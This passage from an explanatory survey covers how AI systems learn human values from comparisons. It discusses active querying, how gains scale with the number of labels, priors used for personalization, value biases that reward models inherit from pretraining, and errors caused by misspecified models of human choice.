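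An uncertain pair may therefore be worth sending to the teacher even if it is a poor training example for the language model. The two methods that gained most from ensembles keep these uses partly separate. DeepMind's procedure sends uncertain pairs to the teacher but also trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and AERO adds pairs with a clear predicted winner. This doesn't explain why Oh and colleagues gained nothing from pairs with large predicted differences, but all their candidates came from a single model, so even the largest differences may have been small.

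### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also projected what would happen with more labels. They fitted this curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed procedures:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels. When n equals a, the win rate is 50%, so the trained model is no better than the starting one. Multiplying the number of labels by ten divides the loss rate by 10^b, so losses fall faster when b is larger. On the fitted curves, the information-directed procedure needs one million labels to reach the win rate that the offline procedure reaches with one billion.

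No procedure had more than 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the information-directed curve fivefold, to a million labels, and the offline curve 5,000-fold, to a billion. The projected gain depends heavily on the ratio between the two curves' exponents. Between the match at 20,000 labels and the projected match at a million, the information-directed count rises 50-fold and the offline count 5,000-fold, which implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the gain at 20,000 labels is ten, the gain at a million labels would be only about 230 with a ratio of 1.8, and about 3,500 with a ratio of 2.5.

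The formula also assumes that every procedure's win rate eventually approaches 100%. Since the win rate is an average of Bradley-Terry probabilities, the gap between the trained model's scores and the starting model's would have to keep growing. A nine-billion-parameter model's win rate will probably level off below 100%. If the information-directed procedure levels off before a million labels, the gain could be far below 1,000. If the offline procedure levels off at a lower win rate than the information-directed procedure reaches, the ratio will be undefined.

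### How much value the extra labels add

Many times more labels may produce only slightly better responses. Anthropic's 2022 study found that reward-model accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that more data improved the reward model, but that reinforcement learning from human feedback had diminishing returns overall. *WorldPM* (2025) used 15 million comparisons from public forums. Its models kept getting better at spotting deceptive answers as the data grew, but showed no such trend on the subjective preferences of small groups of people.

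Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a formula for this in September 2026. With M comparisons and a limit K on how far the language model may move, the gain in true value grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever limit is lower. They assume that the values of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

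gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. So it can't do better than picking the best relevant response among those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which grows very slowly with N. The limit from K arises because a model can concentrate on rare, excellent responses only by moving away from its original behaviour.

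Suppose that K is large enough not to matter and that every response is relevant (p = 1). With 20,000 comparisons, log(40,001) is 10.6 and the ceiling is √21.2, or 4.60 standard deviations above the average response. With 200,000 comparisons the ceiling is 5.08, so ten times as many labels raise it by about 10%.

| | 20,000 comparisons | 200,000 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with p = 1 | 4.60 | 5.08 | 10% |
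| Ceiling with p = 1 and K = 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | none |
| Ceiling with p = 0.001 | 2.73 | 3.46 | 27% |
| Best response in a fully ranked set, p = 1 | 2.75 | 3.11 | 13% |

With K limited to 8, about the same as picking the best of 8,000 responses, the additional labels don't raise the ceiling. They matter more when p is small, because each prompt then has fewer relevant comparisons. The last row shows a gain that a learner could achieve. In the proof's example, the learner ranks 200 responses by comparing every pair, which takes 19,900 comparisons, and then picks the best. With ten times as many comparisons, it can rank 632.

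If one standard deviation equals one unit of value in the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations means that people would prefer the better model's response about 62% of the time. Most users would hardly notice this in a single conversation, but a company comparing two products might care.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among as many as 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation for all three sizes when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96%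 for the two smaller models when random errors changed a third of the labels.

However, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, and on both, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds a similar amount. On the fitted square-root curve, the increase from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons accounts for about a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000.

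The experiment differs from ordinary training in ways that could affect this slope. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve reflects the variety of the prompts as well as the number of labels. They also used the teacher's scores to find the point at which each reward model did best, whereas a developer without access to the true values might stop too early or over-optimize. Finally, they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model instead of training it.

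The theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the values of the responses. DeepMind's procedure chooses pairs using what it has already learned, and its language model writes better responses as it learns, so it may exceed this ceiling. But the formula helps explain how such a large gain in data efficiency is possible, because when the offline curve is almost flat, a slightly better method matches what the offline method achieves with far more comparisons. With p = 1, raising the ceiling by 0.48 standard deviations from its level at 20,000 comparisons takes 200,000 comparisons, and raising it by the same amount again takes 2.5 million. From a million comparisons to a billion, the ceiling rises only from 5.39 to 6.54.

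A method that is ten times as efficient may therefore bring only a modest improvement for a developer who already has 200,000 labels, but it could save a great deal of work for one who has yet to collect them. Making 180,000 fewer comparisons would save 200 hours at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, or 3,000 hours if reading two long responses takes a minute.

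## What prior knowledge contributes

Hardly anyone will answer even 500 questions to personalize a chatbot, so most of a model's information about any one user has to come from other sources, such as other people's answers or its training text.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of questions a learner needs to ask because it leaves fewer possibilities to tell apart. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who differ on seven attributes, such as whether they like long or short answers. Each user cares about two of the seven, in one direction or the other, which makes 84 kinds of user. A learner that knows all 84 needs log₂(84), or about 6.4, bits to identify a new user's kind. Seven questions could be enough if the user never made mistakes and each question split the remaining kinds about evenly. A learner without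 the list would first have to discover that attributes such as length matter.

Seven comparisons is a fair count of the new user's effort, but it leaves out the work of drawing up the list.

### What children infer from five toys

People often need very little evidence to learn about each other. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), preschoolers watched someone take five toys of one kind out of a box. Toys of that kind made up 18%, 50% or all of the box. The children inferred that the person liked those toys when they were scarce, but not when the box held nothing else. In another experiment, with 20-month-olds, the toys made up 18% or 82% of the box, and the toddlers inferred a preference only when the toys were scarce. When the toys were common, seeing the person play with them and enjoy them was not enough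 for the toddlers to infer a preference.

The noisily rational choice formula gives the same pattern. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a person has no preference or that she likes one kind of toy enough to make each toy of that kind about seven times as likely to be picked as any other toy (a difference in value of 2, with β = 1). After she picks that kind five times in a row, the probability that she prefers it is 99.8% if it made up 18% of the box, 94% if it made up half, and still 50% if the box held nothing else. How much the child learns from the same five picks therefore depends on what the child knows about the alternatives.

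*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) showed that a model of this type, which economists use for consumer choices, matches children's inferences in several experiments. In one, by Fawcett and Markson, two-year-olds watched two adults, one of whom liked the same toys as the child. The children then tended to choose a hidden toy that this adult called her favourite. They chose at random when the adults didn't know the hidden toys.

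A prior can also hinder learning. Repacholi and Gopnik found in 1997 that 14-month-olds mostly offered an adult the crackers they themselves liked, even after she had shown disgust at crackers and delight at broccoli. Children of 18 months tended to give her the broccoli. Lucas and colleagues suggest that younger children assume everyone shares the same tastes, because this is the simplest explanation of their few observations, and drop the assumption after meeting enough people whose tastes differ. If so, the older children could learn from one reaction because many earlier observations of other people had taught them how much tastes vary.

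### A human-like sense of similarity

Knowing which actions resemble each other is also useful prior knowledge. A robot scolded for stealing candy should also avoid stealing money, without trying it first. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether a program learns people's values faster and more safely when it judges similarity as people do.

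Wynn and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Ask the police officer for directions to get home." Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100. Each person rated 140 pairs, for a total of 28,000 ratings, or about 23 for each of the 1,225 possible pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions themselves, also from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each of ten values, including morality, honesty, fairness and compassion. Wynn and colleagues averaged the 20 ratings each action received for each value, so their program learned the values of an average person rather than those of any individual.

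The program practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, choosing at each step from ten of them selected at random. It chose by Thompson sampling, a method that draws a plausible rating for each option and picks the option with the highest one, so it sometimes tries actions it is unsure about. It then received the action's average human rating, with a little noise added, and updated its predictions. Next, it chose among the other 25 actions for another 1,000 steps without learning further. Wynn and colleagues measured its average score and how often it chose an action that people had rated below 50.

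The program's measure of similarity stayed fixed throughout. In the main experiment it came from one of 20 language models, and Wynn and colleagues ran the program 100 times with each. They measured how human-like each model was by the rank correlation between its similarity scores and people's. The highest correlation was only 0.40, for GPT-4, and the joint lowest was 0.06, for an older system called doc2vec.

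Programs with a more human-like sense of similarity generally scored higher. On the new actions, the correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity and 0.60 for loyalty, falling to 0.23 for enjoyability. The correlations were weaker during practice, ranging from 0.08 for honesty to 0.36 for morality. The exception was difficulty (how challenging an action is), where human-likeness didn't improve scores on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities.

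The safety results were less consistent. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the more human-like programs chose slightly more actions rated below 50 during practice, but this count gives a 49 and a 2 equal weight. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra actions scored just under 50, and that these programs chose actions rated near zero much less often.

### How a wrong sense of similarity causes errors

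Wynn and colleagues also worked out why prediction error should grow as the program's sense of similarity departs from the person's. Suppose a person has rated two actions, and y₁ and y₂ are the distances of her ratings from the neutral point of 50. Both actions have similarity c to a new action and similarity p to each other, on a scale where 1 means identical. A Gaussian process then predicts that the new action's distance from 50 is

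prediction = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Suppose she rates stealing candy at 10 and stealing a quarter at 20, so y₁ is −40 and y₂ is −30. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If c is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the prediction is −28, which means a rating of 22. Halving the similarity, c, to 0.3 raises the predicted rating to 36. If c is 0, the program predicts a neutral 50 and may well try the action to find out her rating.

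The error is proportional to the mistake in c. A mistake of the same size in p causes a smaller error. With p at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the predicted rating is 15, which is off by 7 points instead of 14. Wynn and colleagues reached the same conclusions for larger numbers of actions that are all equally similar to each other. Their experimental results were consistent with this. For morality, the correlation with scores on new actions was 0.77 when they measured human-likeness only on pairs of one practised and one new action, and 0.50 when they used only pairs of practised actions.

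If two sets of similarity scores have the same average and spread, the typical gap between them is proportional to √(2 × (1 − ρ)), where ρ is their correlation. By this formula, GPT-4's scores are only about 20% closer to people's than doc2vec's are. A model would need a correlation of about 0.77 to halve doc2vec's gap, far higher than any model in the experiment had.

However, the calculation compares the program's prediction with a prediction based on the person's own sense of similarity, not with the rating she would actually give. A human-like sense of similarity helps only if people's similarity judgements relate to the value in question. Wynn and colleagues checked this with a control task in which the score was the number of characters in an action's description. They gave the program either the human similarity judgements or a measure that treats descriptions of similar length as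 alike.

| Similarity used | Value to learn | Average score in practice | Choices below 50 in practice | Average score on new actions | Choices below 50 on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

Human similarity was much better for learning morality and worse for learning text length during practice. Both did badly at predicting the length of new descriptions, though Wynn and colleagues found that results for the length measure there depended heavily on which actions were in the practice set. The second row shows how much a bad prior can hinder learning, since the program made an immoral choice more than half the time despite 1,000 rounds of feedback on only 25 actions.

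The experiments with human ratings always lasted 1,000 steps, so they measure how well the programs learned, not how many observations they needed. A separate simulation with invented scores did count steps. Over more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, programs with more accurate estimates of the similarity between actions needed fewer steps to learn (correlations of −0.61 to −0.74). Programs with poor enough estimates did worse than plain Thompson sampling, which treats every action as unrelated. But the correct similarities in this simulation came directly from the scores the program had to learn, so a program with accurate estimates already had much of the information it was meant to learn.

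Wynn and colleagues also let nine chatbots play the game by reading descriptions and past scores. The worst averaged only 2.9 immoral choices, and most averaged less than one. They probably had little left to learn, since their training had already taught them which actions people consider immoral.

### One user's values from ten or twenty answers

Researchers who personalize language models use other users' answers as the prior. In the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, each user's value model is a weighted sum of a few base functions, which a neural network learns from many users' comparisons. For a new user, the system keeps these functions fixed and learns only the weights, so it has just a few numbers to estimate.

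They tested this on their simulated users against two earlier methods, VPL and PAL. VPL summarizes the user's answers in a hidden code, and PAL places each user at a point in a shared space. Guessing would score 50%.

| Answers from the new user | Reward factorization | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these figures as accuracy at ranking unseen responses, but the table's caption calls them win rates against the original model. Either way, most of the gain comes from the first five answers. A separate model trained for each user needed about 25 times as much data from that user to do as well. Answers to 15 questions chosen by uncertainty worked as well as answers to more than 40 random questions.

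Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system learned from the first 15 answers. Each of the other 15 pairs contained a GPT-4o response and a version rewritten to suit the volunteer, and volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). This is encouraging, especially since the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But volunteers might also have liked responses rewritten for somebody else. Testing them on such responses would have shown how much of the 67% depended on knowing the particular person.

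Larger tests on real users suggest that personal data adds fairly little. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains starting weights so that a few examples from a new user will improve them quickly. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a large pool of unlabelled responses. After roughly estimating a user's taste, its model predicts which of these responses she would like and trains on the confident predictions as if they were her own labels. The table shows accuracy at predicting which of two responses a new user prefers.

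| Dataset | General reward model | One model shared by all users | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, chatbot conversations (Cai and colleagues) | 60.1% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 50 comparisons per new user (Cai and colleagues) | 64.5% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Chatbot Arena, 12 comparisons per new user (Xu and colleagues) | 76.9% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

In all three datasets, the shared model achieves more than 90% of the personalized model's improvement over guessing, without information about who is answering. On PRISM, most of the other personalized methods did no better than the shared model. Accuracy did rise steadily as Cai and colleagues gave the methods more examples per user. In many test pairs, nearly everyone probably prefers the same response, so personal taste would make little difference. A test limited to pairs on which users disagree would better measure what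 a method has learned about each user.

Average accuracy can also hide users whose preferences a model predicts poorly. Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of about 38%, which is below chance, for the lowest-scoring tenth of PRISM users. This is weak evidence that the model gets certain people's values backwards, because PRISM has only about six conversations per user and half of these went into training. If each user had ten test comparisons and the model were 65% accurate for everyone, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% through bad luck.

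### Counting the data behind the prior

Shenfeld and colleagues' dataset of simulated users holds 100 answers from each of 84 users, or 8,400 in total. If the shared approach needs 15 answers from a new user and a separate model would need 25 times as many, the separate model would need 375. Counting the original 8,400, the shared approach uses less data overall once it serves 24 people. Collecting those 8,400 answers would be extremely wasteful for a single user but would hardly matter across a million.

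The type of data matters as well as the amount. A language model playing the users gave all 8,400 answers, so they took no human time, but the resulting prior reflects how a language model imagines people's preferences. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short summary of a user's tastes from her history, which other models can then read. They trained it on 540,000 synthetic examples and 112,000 from existing datasets on books, news and daily life.

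*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses no labels from the user and ranks responses using only a profile of the user's content. On three datasets, it did about as well as VPL, which had labelled comparisons from each user. The profile is still evidence about the user, so counting only labels would miss it.

### When people judge the results

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026) tested personalization with real conversations and human judges, and the results were much less impressive. Language models first inferred facts about users from their past chats. Human annotators chose the facts relevant to a new request, and the models used these to write a personalized response. Judges rated 54.6% of these responses no better than a generic one. Zhang and colleagues also trained several small reward models to predict the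 judges' ratings, but the models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings.

This doesn't directly contradict the 67% win rate, because the judges were three annotators rating responses written for other people. The reward models predicted the annotators' combined ratings and did not model individual users. Agreement between the annotators was only 0.325, which limits how well any model could do but doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If their differences were independent, a model that had learned exactly what they agree on would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of their three ratings. The study collected only 1,101 such judgements, so a shortage of training data may be part of the reason.

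Zhang and colleagues also found that models often infer more than the evidence supports. Of the inferred facts that annotators doubted, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. Another 16% confused the task with the user, for instance by treating the work history in a fictional cover letter as the user's own. Models also judged 40–60% of the facts to be relevant to a given request, compared with about 20% for people. A learner that draws firm conclusions from one observation looks very sample-efficient if nobody checks those conclusions. A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgements caught many of the bad inferences. In a test on 250 facts, asking the model to revise those inferences raised the share of facts that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

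### Starting from a questionnaire

A system can also ask people about their values directly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, November 2026) used a standard psychological questionnaire with 57 items. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale. Averaging about three answers per value gives a score for each of 19 values, such as security, achievement and tradition, relative to the respondent's own average.

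For each request, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and keeps the two values with the highest results. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job. Security and achievement are both rated 1, and her scores for them are 0.8 and 0.3, so the response should emphasize both, with security first. Her highest score is 1.5, for tradition, but the system ignores it because tradition's relevance to this request is 0.

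Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected profiles from 959 Americans and tested 152 especially varied ones on 1,501 dilemmas. Responses matched a user's priorities better when the model was given only the selected values than when it was given the user's whole profile or demographics. Adjusting the model itself towards the selected values improved the match further. The model was hardest to steer towards values about personal success and power.

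Poole and Jahanbakhsh's profile requires 57 ratings, more than the 15 comparisons that Shenfeld and colleagues used, but the same profile can be used for questions on any subject. The prior comes from a list of values that psychologists had developed and tested. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether a response expresses the priorities in a user's profile, and did not try to predict which option she would choose. The two can differ, since someone who rates security highly may still want to hear the case for quitting.

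### Values inherited from the language model

A reward model starts from a language model that already has its own tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for these tendencies in ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study with the same method, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

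Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The effect was medium-sized and held across 54 versions of the question. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any training on preferences.

They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical data, to see how many comparisons would remove the gap. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Across datasets of different sizes, largely closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A pair of reward models from another group had a large gap after more than 630,000,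 but their training method deliberately preserves much of the original language model, so it may have preserved the bias too.

Ten or twenty general answers from a new user are therefore unlikely to remove such a bias. Answers to questions about the bias itself might, because the 100,000 comparisons covered all sorts of subjects and few can have involved a choice between freedom and love. One-word answers are also a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues trained only models with two or three billion parameters. Still, two developers could collect the same answers from the same person and get different models of her values if they started from different pretrained models. Starting from Llama might save a few questions for someone who values freedom above all, while someone who cares most about friends and family might need to answer extra ones to correct the model's bias.

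## Errors that more observations do not remove

Enough comparisons can reduce a value model's initial bias, provided the learner's assumptions about how people choose are correct. If those assumptions are wrong, more observations can increase the learner's confidence in the wrong values.

### The cake by the till

The following example is invented. A woman values her health more than sweets, but her canteen keeps the cake by the till, and she takes cake instead of fruit 60% of the time. A learner watches her lunches to find out which she values more. It starts with even odds and assumes that people choose what they value 80% of the time. On that assumption, someone who values sweets takes cake 80% of the time and someone who values health takes it 20% of the time. Each cake therefore multiplies the odds of "values sweets" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each piece of fruit divides them by 4:

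odds of "values sweets" = 4^(number of cakes − number of pieces of fruit)

In ten typical lunches she takes six cakes and four pieces of fruit, so the odds are 4², or 16 to 1. After 50 lunches they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1. The last column of the table allows for chance variation in the mix of cake and fruit.

| Lunches | Typical cakes | Typical fruit | Odds of "values sweets" | Chance that the odds favour sweets |
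|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 to 1 | 63% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 97% |

With ten lunches the learner has a fair chance of avoiding the wrong answer by luck. With 100 it has almost none.

A better prior only delays the error. If the learner begins 99% sure that she values health, the odds after 50 typical lunches still favor sweets by more than 10,000 to 1. Assuming that people are less reliable also only delays the error. If the learner thinks people choose what they value 55% of the time, the odds for sweets are about 7 to 1 after 50 lunches but 500 million to 1 after 500.

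Observations that look more informative to the learner make the error grow faster. Suppose the learner can also watch her at a quieter counter, where it assumes people choose what they value 95% of the time. It calculates that a choice there provides 0.71 bits at even odds, compared with 0.28 at the usual counter, so active querying would pick the quieter counter. But the cake is just as tempting there, and she still takes it 60% of the time. Each cake now multiplies the odds by 19, and they pass a million to 1 after about 24 lunches instead of 50.

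A learner with a better model of people would reach the right answer from the same lunches. If its model correctly put the rate of taking cake at this canteen at 60% for people who value health and 90% for people who value sweets, the odds would be 22 to 1 in favor of health after ten typical lunches and 5.7 million to 1 after 50.

Testing the learner on new lunches may not expose the mistake. If it infers that she values sweets, it predicts cake every time and is right 60% of the time. If it predicted fruit because she values health, it would be right only 40% of the time. A closer check would show that she took 30 cakes when the learner expected 40. Lowering her assumed reliability to 60% would remove this discrepancy, but "values sweets and chooses them 60% of the time" and "values health and chooses it 40% of the time" would then fit equally well, and the learner could not tell them apart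 however many lunches it observed.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a value model plus a planner, which is whatever process turns her values into actions, including her biases. A value model and a planner explain her behaviour if together they produce exactly what she does. They assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to observe.

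Even then, any value model at all can be part of an explanation. The learner only has to pair it with a planner that ignores values and always produces her actual behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations of this empty kind:

- she values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless;
- she values doing whatever she in fact does at each moment, and her planner picks the most valuable action;
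- she disvalues doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner picks the least valuable action.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the values. Any such program can also generate the person's behaviour with a little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three empty explanations need hardly any more code than the behaviour does, so they are among the simplest possible.

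Favoring simpler explanations also can't separate a person's true values from their exact opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner makes the program only slightly longer. If "values health but gives in to temptation" explains the lunches, so does "wants to be unhealthy but makes planning errors that lead to the same lunches."

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complicated than the empty ones. It would have to state, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs depend on a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program.

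A robot can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the robot follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some value model. Observed behaviour can't rule out any value model, including that one.

### Assumptions that would help

People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. A learner would need some of them too, but a plausible assumption can still be wrong. Assuming that people choose what they value more often than not rules out the reversed explanation of the lunches, but it also misleads the learner about the cake.

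Assuming that some situations reveal a person's values better than others would help more. Suppose the woman picks fruit 90% of the time when she orders lunch a day ahead. If choices made in advance reflect her values, she values health. But her behaviour can't confirm this assumption, because someone who loves sweets and always underestimates tomorrow's appetite for them would order the same lunches.

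The learner could also trust what she says about herself, for example, that she wishes she ate less cake. This is probably the most natural assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Keswani and colleagues also found that some people's moral judgements changed between sessions.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. She may want money, and call because the cards put her chance of winning above 50%. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and call because his confident manner leads her to put that chance below 50%. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read her calculations could tell which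 she wanted, as long as they knew what each part referred to. Working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

In practice, researchers assume a model of how people choose and hope it is accurate enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in that model can cause a large error in the learned values.

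Researchers have proved that a small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the weights learned from her demonstrations. For any set of recorded demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they could construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose demonstrations lead the learner far from her true weights, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. She has an odd habit at precisely the recorded actions, perhaps a steering angle of 12.374 degrees. The habit covers such a narrow range of angles that it hardly changes her overall behaviour, but all of the learner's evidence falls within that range. Nobody is likely to have such a habit, and further demonstrations from her would mostly fall outside the range.

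Hong and colleagues also found a condition that rules out these cases:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour

The divergence is the KL divergence. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the weights. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02. Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the correct model would recover the true weights exactly, so the number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, and the bound shrinks only as the model of the person improves.

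The condition (strong log-concavity) roughly means that people respond to values in a consistent direction. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate it, and warn that relying on the bound where the condition fails could lead to very bad inferences. The bound also allows large errors when the model is badly wrong. For example, the canteen learner predicts that someone who values health will take cake 20% of the time, but the true rate is 60%, which gives a divergence of 0.38.

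In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the learner's model of how people behave went with small errors in the values it learned. One set of experiments used three grids in which simulated people either underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about later rewards. Hong and colleagues calculated these results from exact probabilities instead of samples, so more data would not remove the errors that remained. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its error fell as Hong and colleagues made its model more like the real players. In each task, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of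 the landing pad, so it had few ways to go wrong.

### Biases that teach and biases that mislead

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied larger biases in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, overconfident about their control of events, or irrational in several other ways. They then compared learners that knew about the bias with learners that assumed people were noisily rational.

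A learner that treats a biased person as noisily rational could end up giving her true values a lower probability than its prior did. In one grid, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner assumes she considered both and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one. Every repeat of the walk would strengthen that conclusion.

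When the learner knew the bias, however, an irrational person could teach it more than a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of values. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her values were, so the learner found out almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour provided 1.0 of the two bits needed to tell the four sets apart. In small random environments, every kind of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which the learner learned more from a biased person than from a fully rational one.

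In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. In the case of the woman in the canteen, a learner might avoid most of the error just by knowing that cake within reach tempts people more than it should.

These results don't conflict with Hong and colleagues' bound, because a strong bias makes the assumed model very inaccurate. Chan and colleagues studied only simulated people, partly because researchers trying to infer a real person's true values might also make wrong assumptions about her biases.

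### Options the person never considered

A learner can understand someone's biases and still be wrong about which options she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys a flashy, expensive pack of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If it also assumes that she picks her preferred pack 73% of the time, ten such purchases raise the odds that she prefers the flashy pack from even to about 21,000 to 1, though none of them is evidence about her taste in packaging.

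Freedman and colleagues sorted these mistakes into classes by comparing the person's real options with the ones the robot assumed. They simulated each class 24 times, in grids where the person's route showed how much she minded lava and long walks. The table gives regret relative to a robot that knew the real options, so a negative number means the mistake happened to help.

| Best option | Robot's list of options | Average regret |
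|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds options she didn't have | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Does both | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one, provided the swap doesn't change what the person picks. Average regret in the last row is about nine times that in the row above it, but a few extreme cases dominate the average, and median regret was zero in every class.

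In the worst cases, the option the person picked was the worst of those the robot assumed were available. One simulated person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she could also have taken shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she liked lava and long walks, when she actually disliked both.

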